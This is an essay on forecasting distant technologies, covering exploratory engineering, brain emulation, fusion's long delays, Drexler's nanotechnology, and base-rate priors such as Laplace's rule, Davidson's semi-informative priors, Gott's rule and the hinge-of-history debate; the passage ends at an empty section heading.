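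An engineer arguing from physical law starts from physics that experiments have confirmed. She chooses materials and parts whose behaviour she can calculate, even if better ones probably exist, and leaves wide margins because she can't build a prototype to find her mistakes. If her calculations show that the design would still work, she concludes that devices of this kind are possible. Later engineers will probably find something better, so her result is a lower bound on what they could do.

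*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 book by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, distinguishes two meanings of "buildable". In the broad sense, a design is buildable if it breaks no known law and follows sound engineering practice, given the right tools. In the narrower sense, it must also be possible to build with foreseeable extensions of current technology. Exploratory engineering establishes only the broad sense. It does not show how to get from today's tools to the ones a design needs, what the design would cost, whether anyone would want it, or when it would arrive.

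In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, Drexler says his method explores "the timeless implications of known physical law" and not "the time-bound consequences of human actions". Its results therefore give forecasters no reason to expect a technology at one date rather than another.

### The rocket equation

Drexler's example is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who published the basic equation of rocket flight in 1903:

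Δ*v* = *v*ₑ × ln(*m*₀ / *m*₁)

Here Δ*v* is the change in the rocket's speed, *v*ₑ is the speed of its exhaust, *m*₀ is its mass with fuel and *m*₁ is its mass once the fuel has burned. Reaching a low orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, including losses to gravity and air. Tsiolkovsky proposed burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, which in modern engines gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s. The mass ratio *m*₀/*m*₁ is then e^(9.4/4.4), or about 8.5, so a rocket with a mass of 100 tonnes on the ground would have a mass of 11.8 tonnes in orbit.

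Those 11.8 tonnes have to include the tanks and engines. If they make up 12% of a fuelled rocket, no capacity is left for cargo. But a rocket can have two stages, with the first dropping away when it is empty. If each stage supplies half the speed, each needs a mass ratio of only 2.9, and the 100-tonne rocket can put about 6.5 tonnes of cargo into orbit. Tsiolkovsky analysed such "rocket trains" in 1929.

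The conclusion also holds if the engines turn out much worse than hoped. With an exhaust speed of only 3 km/s, roughly what kerosene gives, a single stage would need an unachievable mass ratio of 23, but three stages with the same 12% for tanks and engines could still deliver 1.8 tonnes. So by 1930 there was a sound argument that chemical rockets could reach orbit.

No one could have used this argument to predict that the first satellite would launch in 1957 rather than in 1930 or 2000. As Drexler says in the Futurismic passage, the physics was well understood, but nobody yet had the engineering expertise and metalworking to build large rockets. How soon these developed depended heavily on war. Nazi Germany paid for the V-2 missile, and the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on a rocket it had designed to carry a nuclear warhead. In a more peaceful century, the first satellite might have come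 decades later.

People also remember Tsiolkovsky because he was right. Nobody seems to have counted how many past exploratory designs were built, so the method has no known hit rate to compare with those of other methods.

### Birds, brains and the Sun

An existence proof is a working example, often from nature, that shows something is possible. Birds proved that things heavier than air can fly, so anyone who claimed in 1900 that physics ruled it out was wrong. But the heaviest flying birds weigh less than 20 kilograms, which left open whether a machine could carry a person. Birds were also a poor guide to the method. Inventors spent centuries trying to copy flapping wings, but the Wright brothers succeeded with fixed wings, propellers and a petrol engine.

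Some arguments about AI start from the human brain. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts, so physics clearly allows a small object to do everything that human intelligence does. This doesn't show that people can build such an object, or that it can be made from computer chips. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) attributes to the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn the view that intelligence may depend on something special to biology. That objection matters less for economic scenarios, because a machine that did all human work would transform the economy even if philosophers denied that it was intelligent.

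The Sun proves that fusion is possible, but it provides almost none of the information an engineer needs to build a reactor. The Sun's own gravity holds its fuel together, which no power station can copy. Its core also produces only about 280 watts per cubic metre, less than a human body of the same volume. A commercial reactor has to fuse its fuel far faster, by a different method.

### The Oxford roadmap

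*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap based on a workshop at Oxford University, contains the most detailed physical argument for brain emulation. Technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and scan them. Software would turn the images into a model of the brain's parts and connections, and a computer would run the model with a simulated body. Researchers would need to know how each part responds to its neighbours, but they wouldn't need to understand how the whole brain produces thought, just as a person can copy a book in a language she can't read.

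How hard this is depends on how much detail the model needs. Sandberg and Bostrom use a scale of eleven levels. For eight of these, they estimated how many operations per second a human brain would require and when a million dollars would buy that much computing. They used two trends, a fast one for supercomputers and a slow one for ordinary computers:

| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Year, fast trend | Year, slow trend |
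|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Connections and the firing of each neuron | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Also electrical currents within each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of chemicals | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| 10 | Every molecule | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

In an informal poll, most workshop participants thought levels 4 to 6 would be enough, though two thought an early emulation might need level 8 or 9. The participants generally agreed that the scans would have to resolve details of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide.

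One of these projections can already be checked. For a project with a billion dollars instead of a million, the roadmap's level 4 date is about 2008 on the fast trend and 2023 on the slow one. Frontier became the first public supercomputer to reach 10^18 operations per second in 2022, and it cost about $600 million, so the slow trend was about right. If it continues, a billion dollars will buy enough computing for level 5 around 2049 and level 6 around 2068.

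*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* depends on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that at some level the finer details stop mattering. Computers have this property, so a program can imitate an old games console by reproducing its logic without tracking electrons. Turbulent water doesn't, because small eddies affect large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that if the brain has no such level, emulating it is infeasible.

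This makes the case for emulation weaker than the case for rockets. Tsiolkovsky's argument used measured properties of known fuels, while the roadmap depends on a claim about biology that nobody has established. Sandberg and Bostrom are open about this and adopt the computer scientist Nick Szabo's rule that anyone who proposes a theoretical technology should list its untested assumptions and the experiments that would test them. Most scenarios for distant technologies lack such a list.

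### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

Mapping has advanced the most. Researchers have complete wiring maps of worms and fruit flies. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents the newest, which covers a male fly's whole central nervous system, about 166,000 neurons. Mammals are much further behind. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest dense map of mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre, or about 0.2% of the whole. That volume contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, the junctions between neurons.

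The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, which is 0.00007% of a brain. People have fully checked the tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. The images fill 1.4 petabytes, so at the same resolution a whole brain would need about 2 zettabytes, enough to fill two billion one-terabyte drives. An international project called SYNAPSE aims to scan an entire human brain, but at a resolution of 300 nanometres, which is too coarse to show synapses.

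Mapping a mouse brain is projected to cost $100 million. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons and 3,000 times the volume. If the mouse projection is right and the cost rises in proportion to neurons or volume, a human map would cost roughly $120 billion to $300 billion. That is comparable to what the United States spent on the Apollo programme in today's money. Costs would probably have to fall at least a hundredfold before a private donor could pay.

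Recording living brains is harder than mapping dead ones. Machines can take years to scan preserved tissue, but a living brain scatters light, so microscopes can't see individual cells more than a millimetre or so below the surface. In mice, researchers have recorded up to a million neurons at once, about 1% of the brain, but at two snapshots a second, which is too slow to catch individual signals. In humans, a single probe can record about a hundred of the brain's 86 billion neurons at once. No team has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once.

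Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that anyone emulating a mammal will have to infer how its neurons behave from their structure. No one can do this reliably yet. They suggest learning the rules for this inference in worms, flies and young zebrafish, where researchers can measure both structure and activity, and then applying them to larger brains. The plan is sensible, but nobody knows how well rules learned from a fish would apply to a person.

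Brain models are already large. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* reports that a team used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The team built the model from databases of cell types and connections, because nobody has a complete wiring map of any mouse's cortex. The simulation is therefore good evidence that computers can handle models of this size, but it provides almost no evidence that anyone can copy a particular mouse's brain.

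Matching a brain's activity isn't enough either, because different settings for neurons and synapses can produce similar activity. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of new data. Because of this problem, the model could predict brain activity well and still be a simulation rather than an emulation.

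Since 2008, computing power has grown roughly on the slower schedule, and mapping has become far cheaper. How much detail matters is still an open question. Experiments on small animals might answer it, but more computing power won't.

### Why fusion is still not for sale

Fusion shows how long a technology can take even when there is excellent evidence that it is possible. Physicists fused nuclei in a laboratory in the 1930s, and the hydrogen bomb released fusion energy on a huge scale in 1952. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out what a reactor would need. The easiest fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. At around 150 million °C, the fuel's density multiplied by the time it holds its heat must exceed roughly 10^20 seconds per cubic metre. At a density of 10^20 nuclei per cubic metre, the fuel therefore has to hold its heat for a second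 or two.

In 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. But the hot fuel gas, called plasma, turned out to be turbulent and leaked heat much faster than expected. Physicists understood the fusion reaction but not how to keep the fuel in place, so a forecaster who checked only the reaction would have missed the problem that caused most of the delay.

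In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California used lasers to deliver 2.05 megajoules to a fuel pellet, which released 3.15 megajoules. This was the first laboratory experiment to get more energy out of the fuel than the lasers put in. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the output was about 1% of the electricity used. ITER, an international reactor under construction in France, was originally due to start in 2016. Its managers now plan to begin using deuterium and tritium in 2039, and it will not generate electricity.

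A power station would face further problems. Fast neutrons from the reaction damage the reactor's walls. Producing a gigawatt of fusion heat for a year uses up about 56 kilograms of tritium, more than the world's civilian stock, so a plant must make its own from lithium. No one has yet shown that tritium can be made this way at the scale of a power station. Even a working plant would have to compete with solar power, whose cost has fallen enormously since Bhabha's prediction.

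The physical case for fusion power in 1955 was stronger than the case for brain emulation is now, yet seventy years later no fusion plant sells electricity. This is a good reason not to treat a sound physical argument as a sign that a technology is close, though one example can't establish a general rule. Estimating how much those decades should lower the probability of fusion itself requires base rates.

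### Drexler against Smalley

*Engines of Creation* (Drexler, 1986) described "assemblers", machines that would build objects by positioning molecules precisely. Drexler's more technical book, *Nanosystems*, followed in 1992. Open Philanthropy's list of the claims includes factories that could double the stock of equipment in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours.

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2001 that such machines could never work. To control a chemical reaction, he said, an assembler would have to hold every atom around the reaction site. Its "fingers" would be too fat to fit in the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. He said the ribosome, which builds proteins in living cells by joining small molecules in a set order, proved that molecular assembly was possible.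 In letters published in 2003, Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and can't make materials such as steel or silicon. He thought pushing molecules together mechanically would not give the control Drexler needed.

The two sides had different burdens of proof, because one working design shows that something is possible, but showing that it's impossible means ruling out every design. In 1926 the chemist Alexander Bickerton argued that rockets could never escape the Earth, because a gram of nitroglycerine holds only about a tenth of the energy needed to lift a gram that far. His figures were about right, but they ruled out only a rocket that lifts all its fuel the whole way, and a real rocket burns most of its fuel early. Smalley's argument about fingers has the same weakness.

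However, an expert can deny that something has been shown to be possible without proving it impossible. Tsiolkovsky could cite measurements for every part of his argument, whereas Drexler relied on long sequences of chemical reactions that nobody had carried out, and small errors could add up. Smalley was justified in saying that Drexler's case was unproven, but not in saying that the machines could never work.

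According to notes published by Open Philanthropy (2015), *Engines of Creation* uses a less conservative standard of proof than *Nanosystems* and covers a wider range of possibilities. The notes add that people sometimes treat a criticism of one of Drexler's concepts as a criticism of another without justification. Refuting the idea of a tiny self-copying robot, for example, does not refute the idea of a factory that uses molecular tools.

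Some of the dispute is now settled. In 2003 a Japanese team used the tip of a microscope to pull a chosen silicon atom out of a surface and put one back, by mechanical force alone. In 2013 chemists in Manchester built a small molecular machine that collected three amino acids in order from a track and joined them together, though far more slowly than a ribosome does. So machines can control some reactions without holding every nearby atom. But nobody has built anything close to a general assembler, and the performance figures remain untested. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or range of products that such systems would eventually achieve, and that conclusion is still reasonable.

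### From "possible" to "inevitable"

A forecaster who knows that a technology is possible still needs an argument that people will build it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a general one in his 2009 essay *The Future of Humanity*. His technological completion conjecture holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The reasoning is that many groups keep looking, so if one group misses a capability or gives it up, another will find it later.

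Bostrom acknowledged that the conjecture could be false. Some capabilities might be possible but too difficult to develop even with unlimited time, and others might be within reach but never pursued. The conjecture is also almost impossible to test, because a supporter can always say that a missing technology hasn't arrived yet. Even if it is true, it does little to help forecasters predict when a technology will arrive. A technology with a constant 0.1% chance of arriving each year is certain to arrive eventually, but has less than a 5% chance of arriving in the next fifty years.

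The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected in 2007 to the way possible future technologies enter arguments about ethics. Writers begin with "if this technology becomes possible" and continue with "then we must deal with its consequences now", which treats the possibility as if it were established. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) found a significant chance that brain emulation would arrive before 2064, provided that it is feasible. Someone who quotes the date without the condition makes the mistake Nordmann described. If there is a 40% chance that emulation is feasible, and a 50% chance that it arrives by 2064 if so, the figure to quote is 20%.

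Nordmann also thought that speculation takes attention away from existing technologies. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that even an unlikely event deserves study if its effects would be large enough. Both points are reasonable, but neither changes the scenario's probability.

Fisher and Severini apply a similar criticism to AI. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to transform society, and "skeptics". They say the two sides differ mainly on three questions that technical knowledge can't settle: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and we could recognize it, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether innovation will outpace the bottlenecks that slow it down. Anyone who calls the transformation inevitable must be certain of a favourable answer to all three, and Fisher and Severini think such certainty is closer to faith than to science.

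Some forecasters claim that a development is inevitable without establishing what will cause it. The writer Vernor Vinge argued in 1983 that we could be more certain of a coming "singularity", a point at which technological change becomes too fast to follow, than of the process that would cause it. Exploratory engineering, by contrast, starts with a specified mechanism. Confident forecasts without a mechanism have a poor record. Fisher and Severini describe how, in the 1900s, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated the growth of coal production and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

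The criticism works less well against someone who gives a probability. Fisher and Severini say that anyone who believes AGI is near must argue that technology will keep progressing exponentially, but AGI could arrive through steady progress or one more discovery. The questions are also more open to evidence than Fisher and Severini suggest, since each new AI system provides some evidence about what machines without biology can do. Skeptics also have to defend their predictions. The forecaster Theodore Modis, whom the paper places among the milder skeptics, fitted an S-shaped curve to American internet use in 2005 and expected it to level off at about 72%, but it's now around 92%.

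Fisher and Severini add that belief in AGI can help to bring it about. Companies and governments that think it's inevitable race to build it first, which speeds up development. So a physical argument can affect when a technology arrives by persuading people to spend money on it. Tsiolkovsky's work had this effect on the Soviet engineers who read it. A forecaster should then count the spending as evidence, but not count the investors' confidence as separate evidence.

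### Can anyone predict a discovery?

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher of science Karl Popper gave a general argument against this kind of forecasting. He argued that the course of history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and that nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow, so nobody can predict the course of history scientifically. Someone in 1900 who could describe in detail how a transistor works, for example, would have been inventing it rather than predicting its invention.

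Defenders of exploratory engineering can reply that a bound on what is possible requires no knowledge of future discoveries. Tsiolkovsky could show that a rocket could reach orbit with a fuel whose energy chemists had already measured, without foreseeing the welding methods or guidance systems that later rockets used. Later discoveries could make the rocket better or cheaper, but they could not make it impossible unless they overturned the physics he had used.

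This is a good reply for rockets, where the known physics covered the whole device. It only partly works for fusion, because in 1955 nobody knew how the plasma would behave. For brain emulation, the bound depends on which details of the brain matter, and that has yet to be discovered. The reply fails for AGI, at least as an argument from design, because nobody can specify a machine that does all human work and calculate from physical law that it would succeed. The case that AGI is possible has to rest on the human brain and the performance of existing systems.

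The reply also does not answer Popper's argument about dates. To predict when a technology will arrive, a forecaster has to predict when people will solve problems whose solutions nobody knows yet. But Popper's argument does not rule out giving a probability. A mathematician who does not know how to prove a conjecture can still estimate a 30% chance that someone will prove it within twenty years, based on how long similar conjectures have taken.

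## Base rates and starting probabilities

The mathematician who looks at how long similar conjectures took is using a base rate. A base rate is how often something happened in a reference class, a set of past cases taken to resemble the present one. A probability that a forecaster sets this way, before studying the details of the case, is called a prior. This is difficult for a technology that nobody has built, because its own record contains only failures. Commercial fusion has arrived in none of the past 75 years, but its chance of arriving next year is not zero.

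### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the past *N* days. The observed frequency is 100%, but three sunrises in a row are no reason to be certain of a fourth. Laplace assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the outset. The probability of a sunrise tomorrow is then (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2), which is the frequency after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

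*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies Laplace's rule of succession to AGI, defined as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person and at no greater cost. It counts from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI. By 2020 there had been 64 years without success, so the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance for the next year and about 20% for the years up to 2036.

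Davidson doesn't trust this answer because the imaginary success and failure imply that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. Counting in months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year, and a forecaster who starts out that optimistic will still be too optimistic after 64 failures.

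### Davidson's version, applied to fusion

Davidson's solution is to choose the first-year probability *p* instead of accepting one half. He calls the result a semi-informative prior, because it uses some general knowledge about research but nothing about the technology's progress. In his preferred version there is still one imaginary success, but the number of imaginary failures is *b* = 1/*p* − 1. After *t* real years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*b* + 1 + *t*). Multiplying the chances of failure for each of the next *n* years cancels nearly everything and leaves

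chance of no success in the next *n* years = (*b* + *t*)/(*b* + *t* + *n*)

If *p* is 1/300, *b* is 299, which means the forecaster initially saw an even chance of success within 299 years.

American physicists began work on a fusion reactor in about 1951, so *t* is 75. For a thirty-year forecast with *p* at 1/300, the chance of no success is (299 + 75)/(299 + 75 + 30), or 92.6%, which leaves a 7.4% chance of commercial fusion. Here are the results for four starting points:

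| First-year probability | Chance within 30 years, as seen in 1951 | Chance of 75 years without success | Chance within 30 years, as seen now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 97% | 1% | 28% |
| 1/100 | 23% | 57% | 15% |
| 1/300 | 9% | 80% | 7% |
| 1/1000 | 3% | 93% | 3% |

Decades of failure should lower an optimist's estimate a lot but barely change a pessimist's. Someone who started with a 1/1000 annual chance of fusion expected to wait centuries, so 75 years without it is no surprise. Someone who started at 1/300 should lower the thirty-year chance only from 9% to 7%. "They have been promising it for seventy years" is therefore a weak argument for a very low probability. Anyone who now gives fusion a 1% chance within thirty years must have thought it extremely hard from the start or have other evidence about it.

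The formula also spreads probability thinly over a long period. With *p* at 1/300, a further 9% falls between 30 and 75 years from now, and the remaining 83% falls after that. No value of *p* can represent a belief that fusion will probably arrive between 2050 and 2070.

A forecaster who can't decide between the four starting points should adjust the weight on each according to how likely it made the seventy-five years of failure since 1951. That failure was very unlikely under Laplace's rule and quite likely under the others. If all four had equal weight in 1951, Laplace's rule now has less than 1% of the total and 1/1000 has 40%. The combined thirty-year chance is about 7%, compared with 13% from a simple average of the last column. Davidson makes the same kind of adjustment for AGI and also reserves some weight for the possibility that the technology will never arrive. If a forecaster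 had given a 20% chance in 1951 that fusion would never be worth selling, and otherwise used 1/300, that 20% would now be 24%, and the thirty-year chance would be 5.7%.

The start date matters less than one might expect. Counting from the first laboratory fusion in the 1930s changes the 7.4% to about 7.1%. For AGI, someone could argue for starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have wanted to automate their work since then. With a *p* of 1/100, counting every year since 5000 BC as a full year of failure cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 0.22%. But hardly any technological progress happened in most of those years, and when Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, the chance rose to 5%.

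The definition of a trial matters more. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted calendar years, 8% when he counted research effort and 15% when he counted computing power, because the last two were growing fast. If each trial is a fixed amount of research, and the next thirty years bring as much fusion research as the past 75 did, then *n* is 75 instead of 30, and the chance at 1/300 rises from 7% to 17%.

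### Choosing a reference class

Most of the disagreement therefore comes down to *p*, which has to come from other cases. If a share *q* of similar projects succeeded within *n* years, the matching number of imaginary failures is

*b* = *n* × (1 − *q*)/*q*

For example, if a quarter of similar projects succeeded within 100 years, *b* is 300 and *p* is about 1/300. Davidson tried four reference classes for AGI. The last column of this table applies his figures to fusion:

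| Reference class | First-year probability | Fusion within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of a serious research field | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 7% to 19% |
| Technologies that transform work and society | below 1/130 | below 13% |
| Transformative technologies that researchers are now trying to build | below 1/100 | below 15% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 11% |

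Davidson thinks the first reference class is the most relevant. He lists 11 scientific and technical goals that researchers reached in a median time of 75 years. But the list leaves out projects that failed, such as alchemists' attempts to turn lead into gold, so the cautious figure includes a correction, though its size is a guess.

The second class sets an upper limit on the probability of AGI. If only two developments in history have changed society as much as AGI would, such changes must be unlikely in any given year, and AGI in particular must be less likely still. This is a sensible reply to people who expect a revolution every decade, but two cases are too few to establish how often such changes happen. The limit hardly applies to fusion, since fusion plants could succeed commercially without transforming society.

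Forecasters can use the third class to check their priors for consistency. A reader commenting on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* points out that the same prior should work for other technologies in these classes, such as mind reading or medicine that extends life faster than people age. Suppose a forecaster lists twenty such projects, all just starting, and gives each a first-year probability of 1/50. She should then expect seven or eight to succeed within thirty years, an astonishing number for one generation. At 1/300 she should expect about two.

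The conjectures have the best data, from a study by AI Impacts, but Davidson considers them the least relevant. This problem is common with reference classes, because cases that are easy to count tend to differ from the one in question, while the most similar cases are few and forecasters have to pick them by hand.

A forecaster in 1955 might reasonably have put fusion in a different class, earlier ways of getting power from the atomic nucleus, whose only member was fission. Chemists discovered fission at the end of 1938, and a Soviet reactor was supplying electricity to a grid by 1954. If sixteen years was the typical time for such a project, *b* is 16 and fusion had a 65% chance of arriving within thirty years. That forecast was wrong, but the base-rate method doesn't rule it out. Fusion was both a nuclear power project and an ambitious research goal, and those two classes gave very different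 probabilities.

Davidson recommends using several reference classes and weighting each by how relevant it seems. For AGI, he settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess, and says others could reasonably differ from his figures by at least a factor of three. For fusion, a factor of three either way from 1/300 gives a starting probability of 3% to 15%. This range comes from judgment as much as from counting, but it is useful because it excludes both 0.1% and 60% as starting points.

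Some critics reject the whole approach. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that Davidson models research as a series of trials. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that a "first trial" of AGI has no clear meaning, so its probability is useless. The complaint is fair if a forecaster guesses *p* directly, but much weaker if she starts with a claim such as "a quarter of projects like this succeed within a century". Then *b* is 300 if she counts in years and 3,600 if in months, and the thirty-year chance for fusion is 7.4% either way.

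Giving every year of research the same chance of success is also unrealistic, since many projects have to finish one step before starting the next. Davidson compared his method with a model in which several steps must happen in order. That model gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades the two agreed to within a factor of two, because neither includes any information about how many steps remain.

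### When the method is worth using

Davidson asks how likely AGI would seem to someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only a yearly report on the inputs to AI research and whether AGI had arrived. On that basis, he puts the chance of AGI at 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100. He means these as starting points, to be adjusted for evidence about AI itself.

In 2026 that other evidence is far more informative than the starting point. With *p* at 1/300, six more years without AGI lower the chance for the next year from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. Over those six years, the length of software tasks that AI models could complete was doubling every few months. A method that only slightly lowers the probability after such years leaves out most of what a forecaster needs to know. The method can also set the probability too high. In 2021 Davidson noted that if the state of AI ruled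 out AGI before 2026, his central estimate for 2036 should fall from 8% to 4.6%.

The method is more useful when there is little progress to measure. Drexler's molecular assemblers, for example, have no price or performance trend to extrapolate. Forty years after he described them, a *p* of 1/300 gives an 8% chance that they will be built within the next thirty years, and a *p* of 1/1000 gives 3%. Fusion is somewhere in between, because physicists can measure how close their experiments come to a working reactor, but there is no price history.

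These figures are not tested forecasts. Davidson suggested checking how well his method would have done on a list of technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter, but he left that for future research.

### Gott's rule

In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott (1993) estimated how long humanity will last by assuming only that the person asking is a random intelligent observer. If someone observes something at a random moment in its existence, there is a 95% chance that the moment falls in the middle 95% of its lifespan. At the earliest such moment, 2.5% of the lifespan has passed and the future is 39 times as long as the past. At the latest, 97.5% has passed and the future is 1/39 as long as the past. Our species is about 200,000 years old, so Gott's 95% range for its total lifespan is about 0.2 million to 8 million years.

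The rule gives something that has lasted *t* years a chance of *t*/(*t* + *n*) of lasting another *n* years. This is Davidson's formula with *b* set to zero. The world has gone 75 years without commercial fusion, so the rule gives a 29% chance that it will arrive within the next thirty years, almost the same as Laplace's rule.

Gott tested the rule on the 313 world leaders who were in power on the day his first paper appeared. *Space Longevity* reports that the 95% range had held for 94.55% of them, with one case still undecided. The calibration is impressive, but the ranges are enormous. For a leader who had been in power for four years, the range ran from five more weeks to 156 more years. Human spaceflight was 32 years old in 1993, and Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the human spaceflight program*, recalls predicting that it would last between 10 more months and 1,248 more years.

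The main objection to Gott's rule came from the physicist Carlton Caves. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), he allows that the rule contains "a grain of truth" but denies that it works for everything. He listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and picked out the six that were more than ten years old. Gott's rule gives each of the six a 50% chance of reaching twice its age. According to The New York Times, Caves offered to bet $1,000 on each of them at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and told Physics World that the choice of old dogs made the bet unfair and that his formula would hold for about 95% of all 24.

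Both are partly right. The rule can be well calibrated over a group not selected by age and still be badly wrong about a particular twelve-year-old dog, because we know how long dogs live. Forecasters usually want to know about a particular case. In *Predicting future duration from present age*, a sequel to the first paper, Caves (2008) concludes that people should use the rule only when the thing has no identifiable time scale.

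Davidson gives the example of a new building that has stood for a month. Gott's rule gives it a 1 in 13 chance of standing for another year. If we also assume that half of all buildings last at least fifty years, we set *b* to 600 months and the chance becomes 98%. Research projects often take decades, which gives them a rough time scale too, so there is seldom a good reason to set *b* to zero for a technology.

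### The hinge of history

Gott treats the present as a random moment, and the philosopher William MacAskill uses a similar idea to argue against claims that our own time is exceptional. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), he borrows the phrase "hinge of history" from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought the next few centuries would be the most important ever. MacAskill examines the stronger claim that people alive today are among the most influential of the astronomically large number who will ever live. He defines influence as how much good a person could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources now instead of investing them.

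Only some technology scenarios imply that one group of people will have more influence than anyone after them. If the first superhuman AI will fix the course of civilization forever, the people who build it will have that much influence. Cheap fusion doesn't imply this, and neither does AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, since later inventions could matter just as much.

MacAskill sets his prior by treating each of us as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If there are a hundred trillion people to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. If humanity settles even a small part of the galaxy, there could be a trillion trillion people, and the chance would fall to 1 in a million trillion.

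A Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this factor gives the odds after seeing the evidence. Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 requires a factor of about 10 million. MacAskill notes that a randomized trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance provides a factor of around 3, and that statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. He finds it hard to believe that informal arguments about future technology could be millions of times stronger than a good trial.

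But people overcome tiny priors all the time. The chance of dealing any particular order of 52 cards is about 1 in 10^68, yet anyone who sees the cards on the table believes what she sees. MacAskill accepts this, and replies that the hinge claim is more like dealing every suit in perfect order. The sensible reaction to that is to suspect that nobody shuffled the pack. In the same way, someone who concludes that she lives at the most important moment in history should suspect her reasoning first. In the third century BC, the Chinese statesman Li Si told his king that they had reached "the one moment in 10,000 ages". (It is an awkward example, since the unification he was urging shaped China for two thousand years.)

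This suspicion is the stronger part of MacAskill's case. It doesn't depend on how many people will live in other solar systems, and the poor record of long-range forecasts gives it some support.

### Which prior to use

Mogensen (2022) objects in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that MacAskill has changed the question. Parfit thought our time was decisive because humanity might not survive it, whereas MacAskill's version assumes a vast future from the start. If we are unsure how many people will live, the prior should be the average of 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of people in millions, rather than 1 divided by the average *N*. These can differ enormously. For example, a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700 to the prior by itself, or about 1 in 77,000, which is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's lower figure.

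The mathematics is right, but almost all of the higher figure comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out. That figure doesn't make it any more likely that we are both exceptionally influential and at the start of a very long future, as in the most ambitious AI scenarios.

Toby Ord suggested a prior that favours early times. It uses the Jeffreys prior, a variant of Laplace's rule that adds half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure, so after *n* failures the next trial has a 0.5/(*n* + 1) chance of success. If each of our species' roughly 2,000 centuries was a trial that could have settled the long-run future, the chance for this century is about 1 in 4,000. Counting only the hundred centuries since farming began raises the chance to 1 in 200. MacAskill objects that the answer depends heavily on the reference class, and that this prior would have placed the most influential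 people in the distant past. Both criticisms are fair, although his own prior also requires an estimate of how many people will live in the future.

MacAskill thinks the best evidence for the hinge claim is the speed of economic and technological change, which can't last. If there is even a 10% chance that the most influential period is one of unusually fast growth, he says, there is at least a 10% chance that we live in the most influential 10,000 years. In a future of a billion years, a random period of that length would have a 1 in 100,000 chance. Fast growth therefore makes up for most of the low prior. But it is much weaker evidence for our own lifetimes over the rest of the next few thousand years, and MacAskill bases his conclusion on this limitation.

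MacAskill argues that people's influence over the distant future has grown over time, mainly because they have learned more, and will probably keep growing. A well-educated European in 1600 believed in witches and could have done little about the distant future. Mogensen points out that this makes us the most influential people so far, which is the kind of claim that is unlikely under MacAskill's own prior.

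### Who has to prove what

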